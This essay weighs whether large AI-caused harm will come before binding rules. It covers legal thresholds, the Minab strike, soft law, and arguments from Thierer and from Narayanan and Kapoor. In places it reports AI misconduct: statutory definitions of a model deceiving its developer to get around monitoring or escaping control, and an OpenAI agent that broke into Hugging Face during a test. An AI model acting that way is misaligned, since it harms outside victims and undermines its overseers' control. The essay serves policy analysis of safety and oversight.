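# Will large AI-caused harm come before formal governance? How far researchers, civil society and companies can find and correct harms without rules

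## What counts as large AI-caused harm, and what counts as formal governance

Artificial intelligence (AI) governance is the mix of laws, standards, company policies and public pressure that shapes how people build and use AI. For years public pressure was the main influence. Researchers would publish a test showing that a product treated a group of people badly, journalists and campaigners would take up the finding, and the company would change or withdraw the product, often without hearing from a regulator. Legislatures began writing binding rules for AI in the early 2020s, and as of December 2026 those rules still cover only part of what AI systems do.

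People disagree about how dangerous this gap is. Put plainly, the question is whether AI will do large damage before binding rules exist to prevent it. One side expects researchers, civil society and the companies themselves to keep noticing harms early and getting them corrected while the damage is small. The other side expects that some harm will spread too far, or strike too quickly, for informal correction to catch it. (Informal correction is a fix, restriction or withdrawal of an AI system that comes about through exposure, pressure or conscience, with no AI-specific rule behind it.)

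Whether large AI-caused harm comes before formal governance depends on how both terms are defined, so people who agree about every event can still disagree about the answer. If a military strike planned with AI counts as AI-caused harm, and only a comprehensive national statute counts as formal governance, then large harm has already come first. The rules came first if AI-caused harm includes only what a system does on its own and California's disclosure law, in force since January 2026, is enough to count as formal governance.

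### Harm and the risk of harm

The legal scholar Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, defines harm as a wrongful setback to an interest, including breaches of rights as well as physical injury. A risk is the chance of such a setback. Writers on AI often confuse the two. Pownall and Kanayama (2025), in *Risks vs. Harms*, point to a Microsoft taxonomy that lists "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm, though a missing fail-safe has not yet hurt anybody, and to a paper by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell that does the same with security breaches. They suspect that companies like to talk about risk because it draws attention away from damage their products have already done. They give no evidence of this motive, but the distinction is worth keeping either way. Alarming test results and near misses, which are events that could have caused large harm but did not, are evidence about risk and don't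 establish that large harm has occurred.

Smuha also sorts harm by who suffers it. Suppose the police use a facial recognition system that misidentifies people of colour more often than others. Each person wrongly stopped as a result suffers individual harm, and the sum of these harms is collective harm. People the system never scans are also harmed, because they have an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally. Smuha calls this societal harm and argues that it can't be measured by adding up individual cases.

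Much of what people complain about in AI has no death toll or damages figure. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) draws on a public repository of more than 1,500 incidents and issues to sort harms into nine categories and sixty-nine subcategories. Its examples include wrongful arrests, companies taking artists' work for training without consent, election deepfakes, and data centres that strain local water and power supplies. The lack of a casualty figure is not a good reason to call them all small, but a question about "large" harm needs a threshold, and the most usable one comes from legislation.

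### The numbers in the California and New York laws

California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, in September 2025. It applies to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, which the legislature identified as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The act defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. This definition is from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text in a database of AI laws. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has the same figures in its amended form, which appears in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the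 general business law* (2026).

Size alone does not bring an event under either law. The frontier model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

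Both states' definitions exclude harm from information that people could get in much the same form from public sources, from a larger software system if the model did not materially contribute to the harm, and from the lawful activity of the federal government. They also do not count a fall in share value as property damage, so an AI-driven market crash that wiped out a trillion dollars of equity would not meet the definition on that loss alone.

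The figure of 50 is somewhat arbitrary. An earlier version of SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to a California Assembly analysis, and the RAISE Act as New York's legislature first passed it set it at 100 or more, according to the National Law Review. Both states halved the number in less than a year. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* gives the threshold as more than 50 deaths, but the statute also counts serious injuries, which makes it much easier to reach.

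Both laws also require developers to report "critical safety incidents", which can be far smaller than the events the laws call catastrophic. A loss of control that injures one person qualifies. So does a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, even if nobody is injured, as long as this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Developers have 15 days from discovery to report in California and 72 hours in New York, or 24 hours in either state if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

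Researchers have borrowed the higher threshold. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist and co-author of a Harvard paper on AI-enabled terrorism, explains in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* that the group set its threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, because some frontier AI laws use those figures. Some forecasts use similar figures. Large harm here means damage on about that scale. The threshold is arbitrary, as a speed limit is, but it is public, and people can check whether an event has crossed it.

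### Three meanings of "AI-caused"

An AI system can be involved in a disaster in different ways. The system itself may act wrongly, as when a software agent given an ordinary task breaks into computers nobody told it to touch. A person may misuse a system that works as designed, for instance to get help with a pathogen. Or people may rely on the system too much, as when an official approves a list of names because the software produced it and there was no time to check it.

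California's legislators had the first two in mind. Their findings refer to "malicious uses and malfunctions", and the list of qualifying events follows that division fairly closely. Weapons assistance is misuse and loss of control is malfunction, while an unsupervised cyberattack could be either. Over-reliance is not on the list. The clause on conduct without meaningful human oversight might cover it if a court decided that a person who approves everything the machine proposes is not meaningfully overseeing it, which is far from certain. Even then, the clause applies only to cyberattacks and a handful of crimes.

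Both laws require AI to have contributed materially to the harm, which is a lower bar than being its sole cause. If a terrorist group plans an attack, buys the materials and uses a model only for the hardest step in the chemistry, the model's contribution could still be material. The exception for publicly available information makes the bar harder to meet, since a developer can argue that the attackers would have found the same recipe in a library.

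Whether informal correction can work also depends on which meaning one picks. A company can patch a malfunction in a model that runs on its own servers, but if people misuse an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, the company cannot recall the copies to fix them. Over-reliance comes largely from the customer's procedures, so a better model may not reduce it and may even worsen it, since people check reliable tools less. A prediction about "AI-caused harm" is hard to score unless it specifies which of these it covers. Casper's group, for example, counts only terrorism, so it would not count an accident that killed a thousand people.

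### The school in Minab

In 2026, during the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed about 120 children. That is more than twice the death threshold in the California and New York laws, in a single incident, so the harm is clearly large enough to count. People disagree about the part AI played.

In November 2026, Newsweek set out the case against the technology in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. Maven, Palantir's military targeting system, had helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press accounts citing US officials attributed the school strike to outdated intelligence, unheeded warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September. Maven reportedly ran on Claude, a model made by the AI company Anthropic. According to The Next Web,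 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the school strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

On these accounts, Minab was not misuse, because the military was using the system for its intended purpose. It may have been a malfunction, but there is no public evidence of one. If AI was a cause, over-reliance is the most likely explanation, but few facts are known. Outdated intelligence can also mislead people who plan without AI. A thousand targets in a day is about one every minute and a half, which suggests that checking was hurried, but many people were working at once, and the average does not show how long anyone spent on the school. To judge whether AI was a cause, we would want to know whether the school would have been on the same target list without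 the software, and whether anyone would then have had time to catch the mistake.

The state laws would probably not cover the Minab strike even if the answer were clear. Their definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal government activity, and SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. If the strike was unlawful, the exclusion would not apply, but the strike would still have to fit one of the forms listed in the definition.

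Whether people count Minab as a large AI-caused harm therefore depends on their definition. The Harvard Gazette's introduction to its interview with Casper, published months after the strike, still places "the first big AI-enabled tragedy" in the future. Someone who includes over-reliance on AI and accepts the press accounts would say it has already happened. The defensible position in December 2026 is that Minab is a large harm in which AI was involved, but that how much AI contributed is unresolved. It should stay in the record even though no model went rogue, but not as a proven case for the pessimists.

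### Harm spread thinly

The other hard case has no date and no place. Imagine a shopping assistant with 100 million users that steers each of them into wasting $20 a year. Together they lose $2 billion, twice the figure in the statutes. No user has much reason to sue, and there was no day on which anything happened. The same sum can be done with lives. If a chatbot brings about one extra death for every ten million users, then with a billion users it accounts for a hundred deaths, each of which looks from outside like a private tragedy. (Families who have sued chatbot makers describe such deaths one at a time.)

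A threshold that requires a single incident will not cover this. One could argue that the release of a faulty model is the single incident and that all the later harm "arises from" it. Neither law defines the phrase, so the argument is open, but the harm would still have to take one of the listed forms, and the harm from bad shopping advice does not.

Smuha explains why harm of this sort tends to go unchallenged. People often do not know that an AI system has affected them, or cannot prove it. Those who do know may find their own loss too small to justify a complaint. Others have agreed to give up a protection for convenience, although the effects fall on third parties who did not consent. Societal harm also often appears long after the system came into use, and developers, suppliers and customers each contribute a little to it without feeling responsible for the total. Smuha compares this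 with pollution, where one discharge may be fairly harmless but the accumulation is not. Under European environmental law, authorities must assess the impact of large projects beforehand, a public agency monitors the environment, and members of the public can challenge decisions without showing that they were hurt, so protection does not depend on an injured individual going to court.

Thinly spread harm builds slowly, which leaves more time to notice it and correct it informally, but Smuha's analysis suggests that this time may go unused. Abercrombie and colleagues argue that without legislation and reporting standards, companies have little incentive to acknowledge harms that could expose them to legal or financial trouble. The record will then be thinnest where there are no rules, so "we have seen no large harm so far" is weaker evidence than it sounds. The cleanest way to handle thinly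 spread harm is to total it over a stated period, such as a year, and keep that total separate from the count of single disasters.

### Formal governance, soft law and general law

Formal governance means binding rules on AI that a public authority has made and can enforce. Soft law means standards, pledges and codes that set expectations but that no authority can enforce. The United States has a great deal of soft law. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary vetting regime for advanced models, according to *AI Legislative Status* by the law firm Buchanan. In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump, which is also voluntary. It rests largely on measures such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst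 harms* (2026).

Soft law and formal governance can be hard to tell apart. The White House's AI task force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a Senate bill requiring approval before release as, in effect, a formal version of what the administration already does. A company that depends on government goodwill may treat a White House request much like an order. But no court can enforce the request, and the next official can drop it, so it counts as soft law.

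SB 53 falls just on the formal side of the border. A large developer must write a safety framework covering how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, publish it and comply with it. The state can then penalise a company for breaking its published promises. Brookings describes this as a move from self-regulation to a statutory system with concrete duties. That is right about enforcement, but the company decides much of what the framework contains. It can also weaken the framework, provided that it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act now takes the same approach. Its first version would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended text contains no such ban. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds signs of a wider consensus on regulation through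 published safety frameworks. These laws are formal governance, but they mainly require companies to publish their safety frameworks and follow them.

General laws on negligence, consumer protection, fraud, discrimination and data protection applied to AI products before there were any AI statutes, and they still do. SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave those duties in place. A company that fears a negligence verdict may fix a product quickly, but that fix counts as informal correction because the law behind it is not specific to AI. This classification favours the optimists, because it credits society's existing defences with everything that courts achieve under older law. Their critics can fairly reply that such law mostly applies after someone has been hurt.

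### What "before formal governance exists" can mean

On the most literal reading, "before formal governance" means before any binding AI rule exists. No future disaster could meet that definition, because such rules already exist. China and the European Union have had them for months or years, depending on the rule, and the US Congress, which has passed no general framework, has made it a crime to share certain AI-generated deepfakes. This reading is not very useful, because it counts any AI rule as formal governance, even one unrelated to the harm in question. A law against deepfakes, for example, does nothing about pathogens.

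Under a stricter definition, formal governance counts only if a binding rule covers the harm in question. No such rule covers Minab, because the EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes and the American state laws exclude lawful federal activity. Thinly spread harm is mostly not covered either. Even a bill that responds to an event can fail to cover it. Two days after OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached the AI platform Hugging Face, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of powerful systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers incidents outside structured testing and systems on offer to third parties. The Hugging Face breach, however, began inside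 a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released.

On the strictest reading, a rule counts as formal governance only if someone enforces it. A statute may have passed but not yet taken effect, or its penalties may be too small to change what a company does. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. For the smallest of them, that is just under 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. New York allows $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Penalties of this size may matter for the publicity they bring, but they are small compared with a decision worth billions.

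Of these readings, the one about coverage is the most useful, because it requires anyone who says that large harm will come before formal governance to name the harm they mean and the rule that will take effect only after it. Enforcement is then a second check on claims that meet this requirement.

### What is in force in December 2026

| Rule | Status | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, prohibited practices | In force since February 2025 | Bans on uses such as social scoring |
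| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, Commission enforcement powers since August 2026 | Documentation for all; risk assessment and incident reports for the most powerful |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Original date August 2026; Commission proposed postponement | Risk management, human oversight and record-keeping in areas such as hiring and credit |
| China, generative AI measures | In force since August 2023 | Duties on public services, including content controls |
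| California, SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports |
| New York, RAISE Act | Enacted, takes effect January 1, 2027 | Much the same as California, with faster reporting |
| UK | No general AI statute | Existing regulators apply existing law |
| US Congress: FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts | Proposed | A federal regulator for frontier AI |

The EU AI Act's high-risk duties may not be binding in December 2026. Article 113 staggers the Act's start dates, and most of these duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them to no later than December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for AI inside products already covered by EU safety law. The Act's duties on general-purpose models bear most directly on large harm, and they do not use the American numerical thresholds. Under the Act, a "serious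 incident" can be a single death or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, so the term covers some harms that a casualty threshold leaves out.

China has regulated AI through separate binding rules that deal mainly with what the public sees and reads. Rules on recommendation algorithms came in 2022, rules on synthetic media and public generative AI services in 2023, and compulsory labels for AI-generated content in September 2025. In Britain, Business Quarter reported in December 2026 that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, had indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated AI bill.

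California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law*, 2025). It protects whistleblowers and covers perhaps five to eight companies, by Brookings' estimate. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and its amendments on March 27, 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). If a disaster happened in the last weeks of 2026, New York would have a frontier AI law that did not yet apply. Illinois also has a frontier safety law, one of three state laws that the original FRONTIER Act would have brought under federal control (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

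As introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November Representative Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, released a revised outline that keeps state laws where they protect people more than the federal law would. On December 4, Hashim and colleagues counted the bill among three serious federal proposals, along with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, have it establish evaluations of advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place.

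The bills differ in how much they would require. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, whereas the MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. Most of its measures would start only 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed it and the president signed it on the first day of the new session in January 2027, those measures would begin in the middle of 2028.

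## The argument that society can correct AI harms without formal rules

Until a federal law takes effect, the United States will rely on state disclosure laws, on older general law, and on people noticing problems and getting companies to fix them. Some writers think this is good enough, and a few think it is better than anything Congress is likely to produce. They rarely set out their case step by step, but it seems to need four premises:

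1. Someone notices a harm while it is still small.
2. Once people know about the harm, whoever controls the system has enough reason to fix or withdraw it.
3. The fix comes before the harm is large.
4. The developer can still contain what it has released.

If all four are true, large harm is unlikely even without formal rules.

The premise about timing is that the time to notice a harm and the time to correct it add up to less than the time the harm takes to become large. Time to notice runs from the start of the harm until someone able to raise the alarm recognises it, and time to correct runs from then until the change that stops the harm. A biased hiring tool that wrongs a few hundred applicants a month leaves plenty of time for both, while a program that copies itself across the internet overnight leaves very little. Containment is a separate condition because even a fix written within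 hours does not reach copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

The premises also have to hold in nearly every dangerous case, not just the typical one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the four premises holds 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, and that society faces twenty harms that would become large if nobody stopped them. The chance that at least one is not stopped is about 55 percent. A long record of successful corrections therefore doesn't rule out a disaster. An optimist could answer that twenty is too many, or that society gets several chances to catch each harm.

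### Thierer on trial and error

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, has long argued for "permissionless innovation". According to R Street's *The high price of regulating AI*, this means that experiments should go ahead unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and that targeted law should handle specific abuses. The reasoning is that nobody can list in advance everything a new product will do wrong, so people find its faults by using it and engineers learn from each failure what to repair. R Street's *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right* (2023) says the best solution to technological problems "usually lies in more innovation, not less".

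Trial and error works well when the errors are small enough to survive and learn from. The four premises concern whether AI's errors will be that small, so the method's past success with other products is only indirect evidence for them.

In *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium*, Thierer (2022) argued that government agencies are overwhelmed and that soft law, which he described as informal, iterative, experimental and collaborative, is filling the gap they leave. Thierer (2023) applied this to AI in *Flexible, Pro-Innovation Governance Strategies for Artificial Intelligence*. He thought one-size-fits-all mandates were unlikely to work and pointed to organisations that were already developing best-practice frameworks, impact assessments and algorithmic audits, which are structured tests of a system for a particular harm. He does not expect companies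 to correct themselves unprompted. Audits help people notice harms and professional standards give companies a reason to act, but soft law does much less to contain harms.

Some defenders of soft law are less enthusiastic. Marchant, in *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, calls it flawed but perhaps better than every alternative. The Federation of American Scientists says it is fast and gets companies to help write the rules instead of fighting them. But a company that departs from the voluntary risk assessment framework under Executive Order 14409 risks only bad publicity.

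In April 2025, *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Thierer, 2025) asked Congress to hold off new AI rules for a time so that policymakers could learn first. In September 2026, R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), which Thierer wrote with Nicholas Thielman, attacked a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The bill would pause advanced AI development, create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison. After the November elections, in R Street Institute's *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (2026), Thierer predicted that the new Democratic Congress would not pass a comprehensive AI law. He expected states to keep adding "fear-based red tape" that weighs most on smaller firms.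 These arguments about the drawbacks of rules help in judging whether rules would do better, but they do not show that anyone will catch a fast-moving harm in time.

### Narayanan and Kapoor on slow diffusion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a reason to believe the premise about timing. *AI as Normal Technology*, their essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, uses "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so AI may still transform society. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products, deciding to use them, and diffusion, which is their term for the spread of those products through society. They think benefits and risks arise mainly from deployment. A laboratory can make a sudden advance, but it won't affect much until people change their habits and organisations change their procedures.

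Narayanan and Kapoor's figures are from the early years of chatbots. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. Electricity took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to show up in productivity statistics, because factories had to reorganise around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the slowest adoption where mistakes do the most harm. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis from the health software company Epic, which looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Its training data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Hospitals learn caution from failures like this, but they were already using the tool when its weakness became clear. Slow adoption limits how many people a bad product reaches, but some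 patients are still exposed to it.

On incentives, Narayanan and Kapoor are more favourable to regulation than the four-premise argument requires. They expect market forces to be enough in many cases and want safety regulation to fill the gaps. Their best example of market forces working is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and did well, Cruise was more aggressive and was due to shut down in 2025, and Uber, with a notoriously lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit. They think safety helped cause these outcomes. But much of Cruise's trouble came from a regulator taking away its licence. They also describe how steamboat operators, meatpackers and mining companies competed by cutting safety until regulation made them bear the cost. As a review in Jotwell points out, Narayanan and Kapoor object only to AI safety laws they consider overly aggressive, such as the California bill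 that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Someone who opposes all new rules can use their account of diffusion, but their conclusion doesn't support that position.

Their second argument is about resilience, the capacity of a society to absorb a shock and keep working. A phishing email, for example, tricks an employee into giving up a password. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketer or a thief, so making the model refuse is a poor defence. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work whichever model the thief used. Defences like these offer a way around the containment problem, because other people can limit the damage a model does even if nobody can recall it. Most of them need no AI law, but Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend some formal governance, such as whistleblower protection and compulsory reporting of harmful events.

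### What they have changed their minds about

In a May 2026 essay on whether AI is normal, the journalist Derek Thompson accepted much of the economic argument but thought the dangers called for exceptional government powers. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They acknowledge that slow adoption does not protect against misuse, because attackers don't have to wait for organisations to change. They put the gap between frontier and publicly available capabilities at a few months at most and call governments' record on building resilience underwhelming.

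They still prefer resilience to restrictions on who may have powerful models. Automated tools have been better than unaided people at finding software flaws for years, and although anyone could download them, the tools became a standard part of defence. But when computer worms first spread across the internet, attackers completely upset the balance between attack and defence for a while, and 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites and search engines. Society adapted only after the attacks had caused billions of dollars in damage, which is well past the threshold for large harm if they are counted together.

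Narayanan and Kapoor revised their view more substantially after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test that summer. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (2026), they admit that they were "too confident that companies would take basic control precautions", paid too little attention to dangers during development, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking in particular. They say that known methods of restricting what agents can reach would have prevented the break-in, and that OpenAI did not use them. This casts doubt on the premise about motive, because OpenAI had a reputation to protect and strong commercial reasons to avoid attacking another company.

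Narayanan and Kapoor also find support for their view in the same events. The misbehaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces, and the public reacted fiercely. This is some evidence that people notice misbehaviour early, but it is weaker than it looks because agents that hid their traces well would be missing from the record. Narayanan and Kapoor now want the law to make clear that companies are liable for what their agents do. They also want standards for how AI companies run themselves. They call it an open question whether the outcry will change the companies' behaviour.

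### The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

In 1980 David Collingridge of Aston University described a dilemma in controlling technology. Early on, people can still change course but do not know enough about the harm to justify doing so. Later they know about the harm, but change has become slow and expensive. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman illustrates this in *When to Regulate AI* with a British royal commission that studied motor cars in 1906, before they were common. The commission thought the chief danger was dust from the roads. Transport now produces about a quarter of energy-related carbon dioxide emissions, and governments that try to cut them meet economic and political resistance.

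The pacing problem is that technology can change exponentially while law changes in small steps. It makes the Collingridge dilemma worse but is a separate problem, because even a legislature that could pass a bill overnight would not know what to put in it before the harm appeared.

People who want to wait argue that policymakers don't yet know enough to regulate AI well. Writing in Lawfare about tools such as AI companions, one contributor argues that policymakers are far more likely to err by acting rashly than by delaying, because good policy comes from experience and hasty lawmakers get the details wrong. Critics of waiting worry that AI will be harder to control later. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* criticizes the Anthropic chief executive's plan to require transparency first and use what it reveals to write stricter rules. California did not pass SB 53, a fairly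 light disclosure law, until September 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Amodei expected powerful AI within one or two years, so if the next law takes as long, it will arrive after the systems it is supposed to govern.

Both sides read Collingridge correctly, so the dilemma cannot settle their dispute. The choice between acting early and waiting should depend on which mistake is harder to undo. A legislature can repeal a bad law, although the products and companies lost to it may not come back. But nobody can reverse a death or recall a model that thousands of people have copied. This favours acting early on the few harms that could be both sudden and irreversible, and waiting on most others.

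Collingridge himself advised worrying less about prediction and keeping decisions flexible or reversible. An AI developer might first offer a model to a small group through its own servers, where it can still switch the model off, and a legislature might give its rules an expiry date. Mint's *America should not imprison frontier AI* describes a similar approach to releasing models as an emerging norm, with an evaluation period followed by a staggered release to trusted institutions. Keeping releases reversible can conflict with giving defenders wide access to powerful models, as Narayanan and Kapoor want, because the more widely a developer shares a model's parameters, the less it can take back.

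### Rules that came too early

The usual example of a premature rule is China's provisions on "deep synthesis" services, which generate or alter media. The country's internet regulator issued them on November 25, 2022, requiring providers to label synthetic content and tell users about it. OpenAI released ChatGPT five days later. Neuillé (2025) argues in *"The Chicken Or The Egg" Of AI Regulation* that the provisions suited a technology of limited reach and were inadequate once the public adopted it. The term "deep synthesis" never caught on either. The regulator's separate measures for generative AI took effect in August 2023.

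The example shows that a rule can go out of date within a week, but not that the rule did much damage. Labelling remained a sensible requirement after ChatGPT, and China extended it in 2025. The regulator also put new rules in force in less than nine months. China's government can revise rules more quickly than Congress can, so the same mistake in the US might last much longer.

Colorado's rule-makers fared worse. According to the newsletter essay *Fifty Legislatures, One Machine*, the governor signed the country's first comprehensive AI statute in May 2024, and the legislature then postponed its start date twice. In April 2026 xAI sued to block the law, and the Justice Department joined the suit. In May the state replaced the law before it had taken effect. The new version kept disclosure and record-keeping requirements but dropped the duty of care, the risk assessments and the impact assessments.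 These events fit either a legislature that wrote a rule before it understood the subject or one that gave way under legal pressure from a company and the federal government.

A rule can also survive but be poorly suited to the incidents it has to cover. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the EU wrote its definition of a "serious incident" for AI systems in use and did not adapt it when it added duties for general-purpose models. Of the four kinds of incident the definition lists, only serious harm to property or the environment could plausibly cover the Hugging Face break-in.

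### The argument that informal correction will fail

The opposing argument does not need to show that informal correction usually fails. It can be put like this:

1. For at least one kind of harm, the damage becomes large before the fix arrives, or the developer cannot contain what it has released.
2. Harm of that kind is reasonably likely to happen before binding rules cover it.
3. Binding rules would prevent or reduce it better than informal correction does, even allowing for the ways in which rules go wrong.

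The first two premises are enough to support a forecast that large harm will come before formal governance, but the claim that legislatures should act also requires the third. People often argue for the forecast and then assume they have also shown that legislatures should act.

The easiest case to imagine of correction coming too late is a cyberattack, where software does the work and no human has to be awake. Containment fails most clearly with open-weight models. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) adds an earlier difficulty, which is noticing the harm at all. The companies had not released the models behind the summer's incidents, which included attacks on Hugging Face and on government websites in Australia and the United States, so journalists and academics could not test them. Only the companies and the victims were in a position to notice.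 MacCarthy and Beier also cite a report that the companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which experiments went wrong, though the number alone gives little indication of how serious they were.

Slowly developing harm can also go uncorrected, even when there is time to act, if nobody has both a clear case and a strong enough reason to do so. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport with social media. When a car crashes, people can usually trace the fault, and the maker's reputation suffers at once. But researchers still disagree about whether recommendation algorithms make people miserable or angry. Narayanan and Kapoor think market forces were arguably insufficient to correct social media's harms, and that regulators were also slow.

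Rules have some advantages over pressure. They can require precautions before anyone is hurt, apply to companies that don't care about their reputation, and cover development work that outsiders never see. The steamboat and meatpacking cases are good evidence that rules can work, since companies stopped competing by cutting safety once they had to bear the consequences. But these cases give little evidence that rules will come in time to prevent harm. The Mint editorial observes that new rules often follow disasters, and cites the Federal Reserve, founded after the Panic of 1907, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, founded during the Great Depression.

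### Whether formal rules would do better

Rules can be late, weak or written to suit the companies they govern, and each of these counts against the third premise. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock, who do not take Thierer's side, expect AI to be even harder to regulate than earlier technologies, which have been regulated with mixed success.

The Hugging Face case shows why it is hard to write rules in time. A law requiring known control methods during testing would probably have prevented the break-in. But Narayanan and Kapoor, who study AI risk professionally, say they had paid too little attention to dangers at that stage, so a legislature probably would not have written such a law beforehand. A general duty, such as liability for whatever a company's agents do, does not require lawmakers to foresee how harm will happen. The company would still have to guess which precautions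 matter, though, and liability helps little if the damage exceeds what the company can pay.

For containment, the more serious objection is that formal rules would be too weak. According to Mint, China's best models are only months behind America's, and most are open-weight. A US ban would not stop Chinese developers from releasing them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that keeping powerful models out of circulation would require licensing, limits on open-weight models and even limits on paid access to capable ones, and that these controls would have to tighten as training gets cheaper. So a national law would struggle to prevent the kind of harm that informal correction handles worst. An international agreement might do better, but it would be much harder to achieve. A national law could still be worthwhile if it delayed the spread of powerful models by a few months and defenders used that time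 well.

The worry about capture is that only large companies can afford compliance. In testimony to a House hearing in September 2025, Thierer quoted the line "paperwork favors the powerful". Some people who do not share his politics have the same suspicion. Talking Points Memo's *Trying to Make Sense of the AI Experts* notes that a regulatory pause would partly freeze the leading laboratories' advantage just as the two largest prepare to go public, though it also warns against dismissing the safety concerns. The objection is strong against broad duties on everyone who builds an AI product, but weaker against laws like SB 53, which covers only a handful of companies.

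Even without a statute, the government may not leave companies and the public to sort things out. In mid-June 2026 the Trump administration put export controls on Anthropic's newly released model Fable. The controls applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic decided it could comply only by blocking everyone. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, after the company had adjusted its safety protections. Mint complains that the government seemed to make up the rules as it went along. A company facing that kind of discretion might reasonably prefer even a mediocre law.

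The two sides disagree less about modest rules than their rhetoric suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor support transparency requirements, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, and say that many people who don't see AI as a normal technology want the same things. As of May 2026, they had seen no concrete federal action on any of these. The harder disagreement is over whether a government should be able to block the release of a model that hasn't yet hurt anyone.

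## How academics, civil society and journalists find harms from outside

The case for informal correction assumes that someone notices a harm while it is still small. That person often has no connection with the company that built the system. University researchers run tests, campaign groups collect complaints, reporters obtain documents, and users post screenshots of errors. How early they notice a harm depends a good deal on whether it is easy to detect with one of these methods.

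### Audits and the LAION-5B images

Academics who audit AI systems often use a method similar to that of the first audit studies, which government economists developed to detect racial discrimination in housing. The researcher sends the system many pairs of inputs that differ in only one respect, such as two job applications that are identical except for the name, and compares the results. If the results differ by more than chance would produce, the name is probably the cause.

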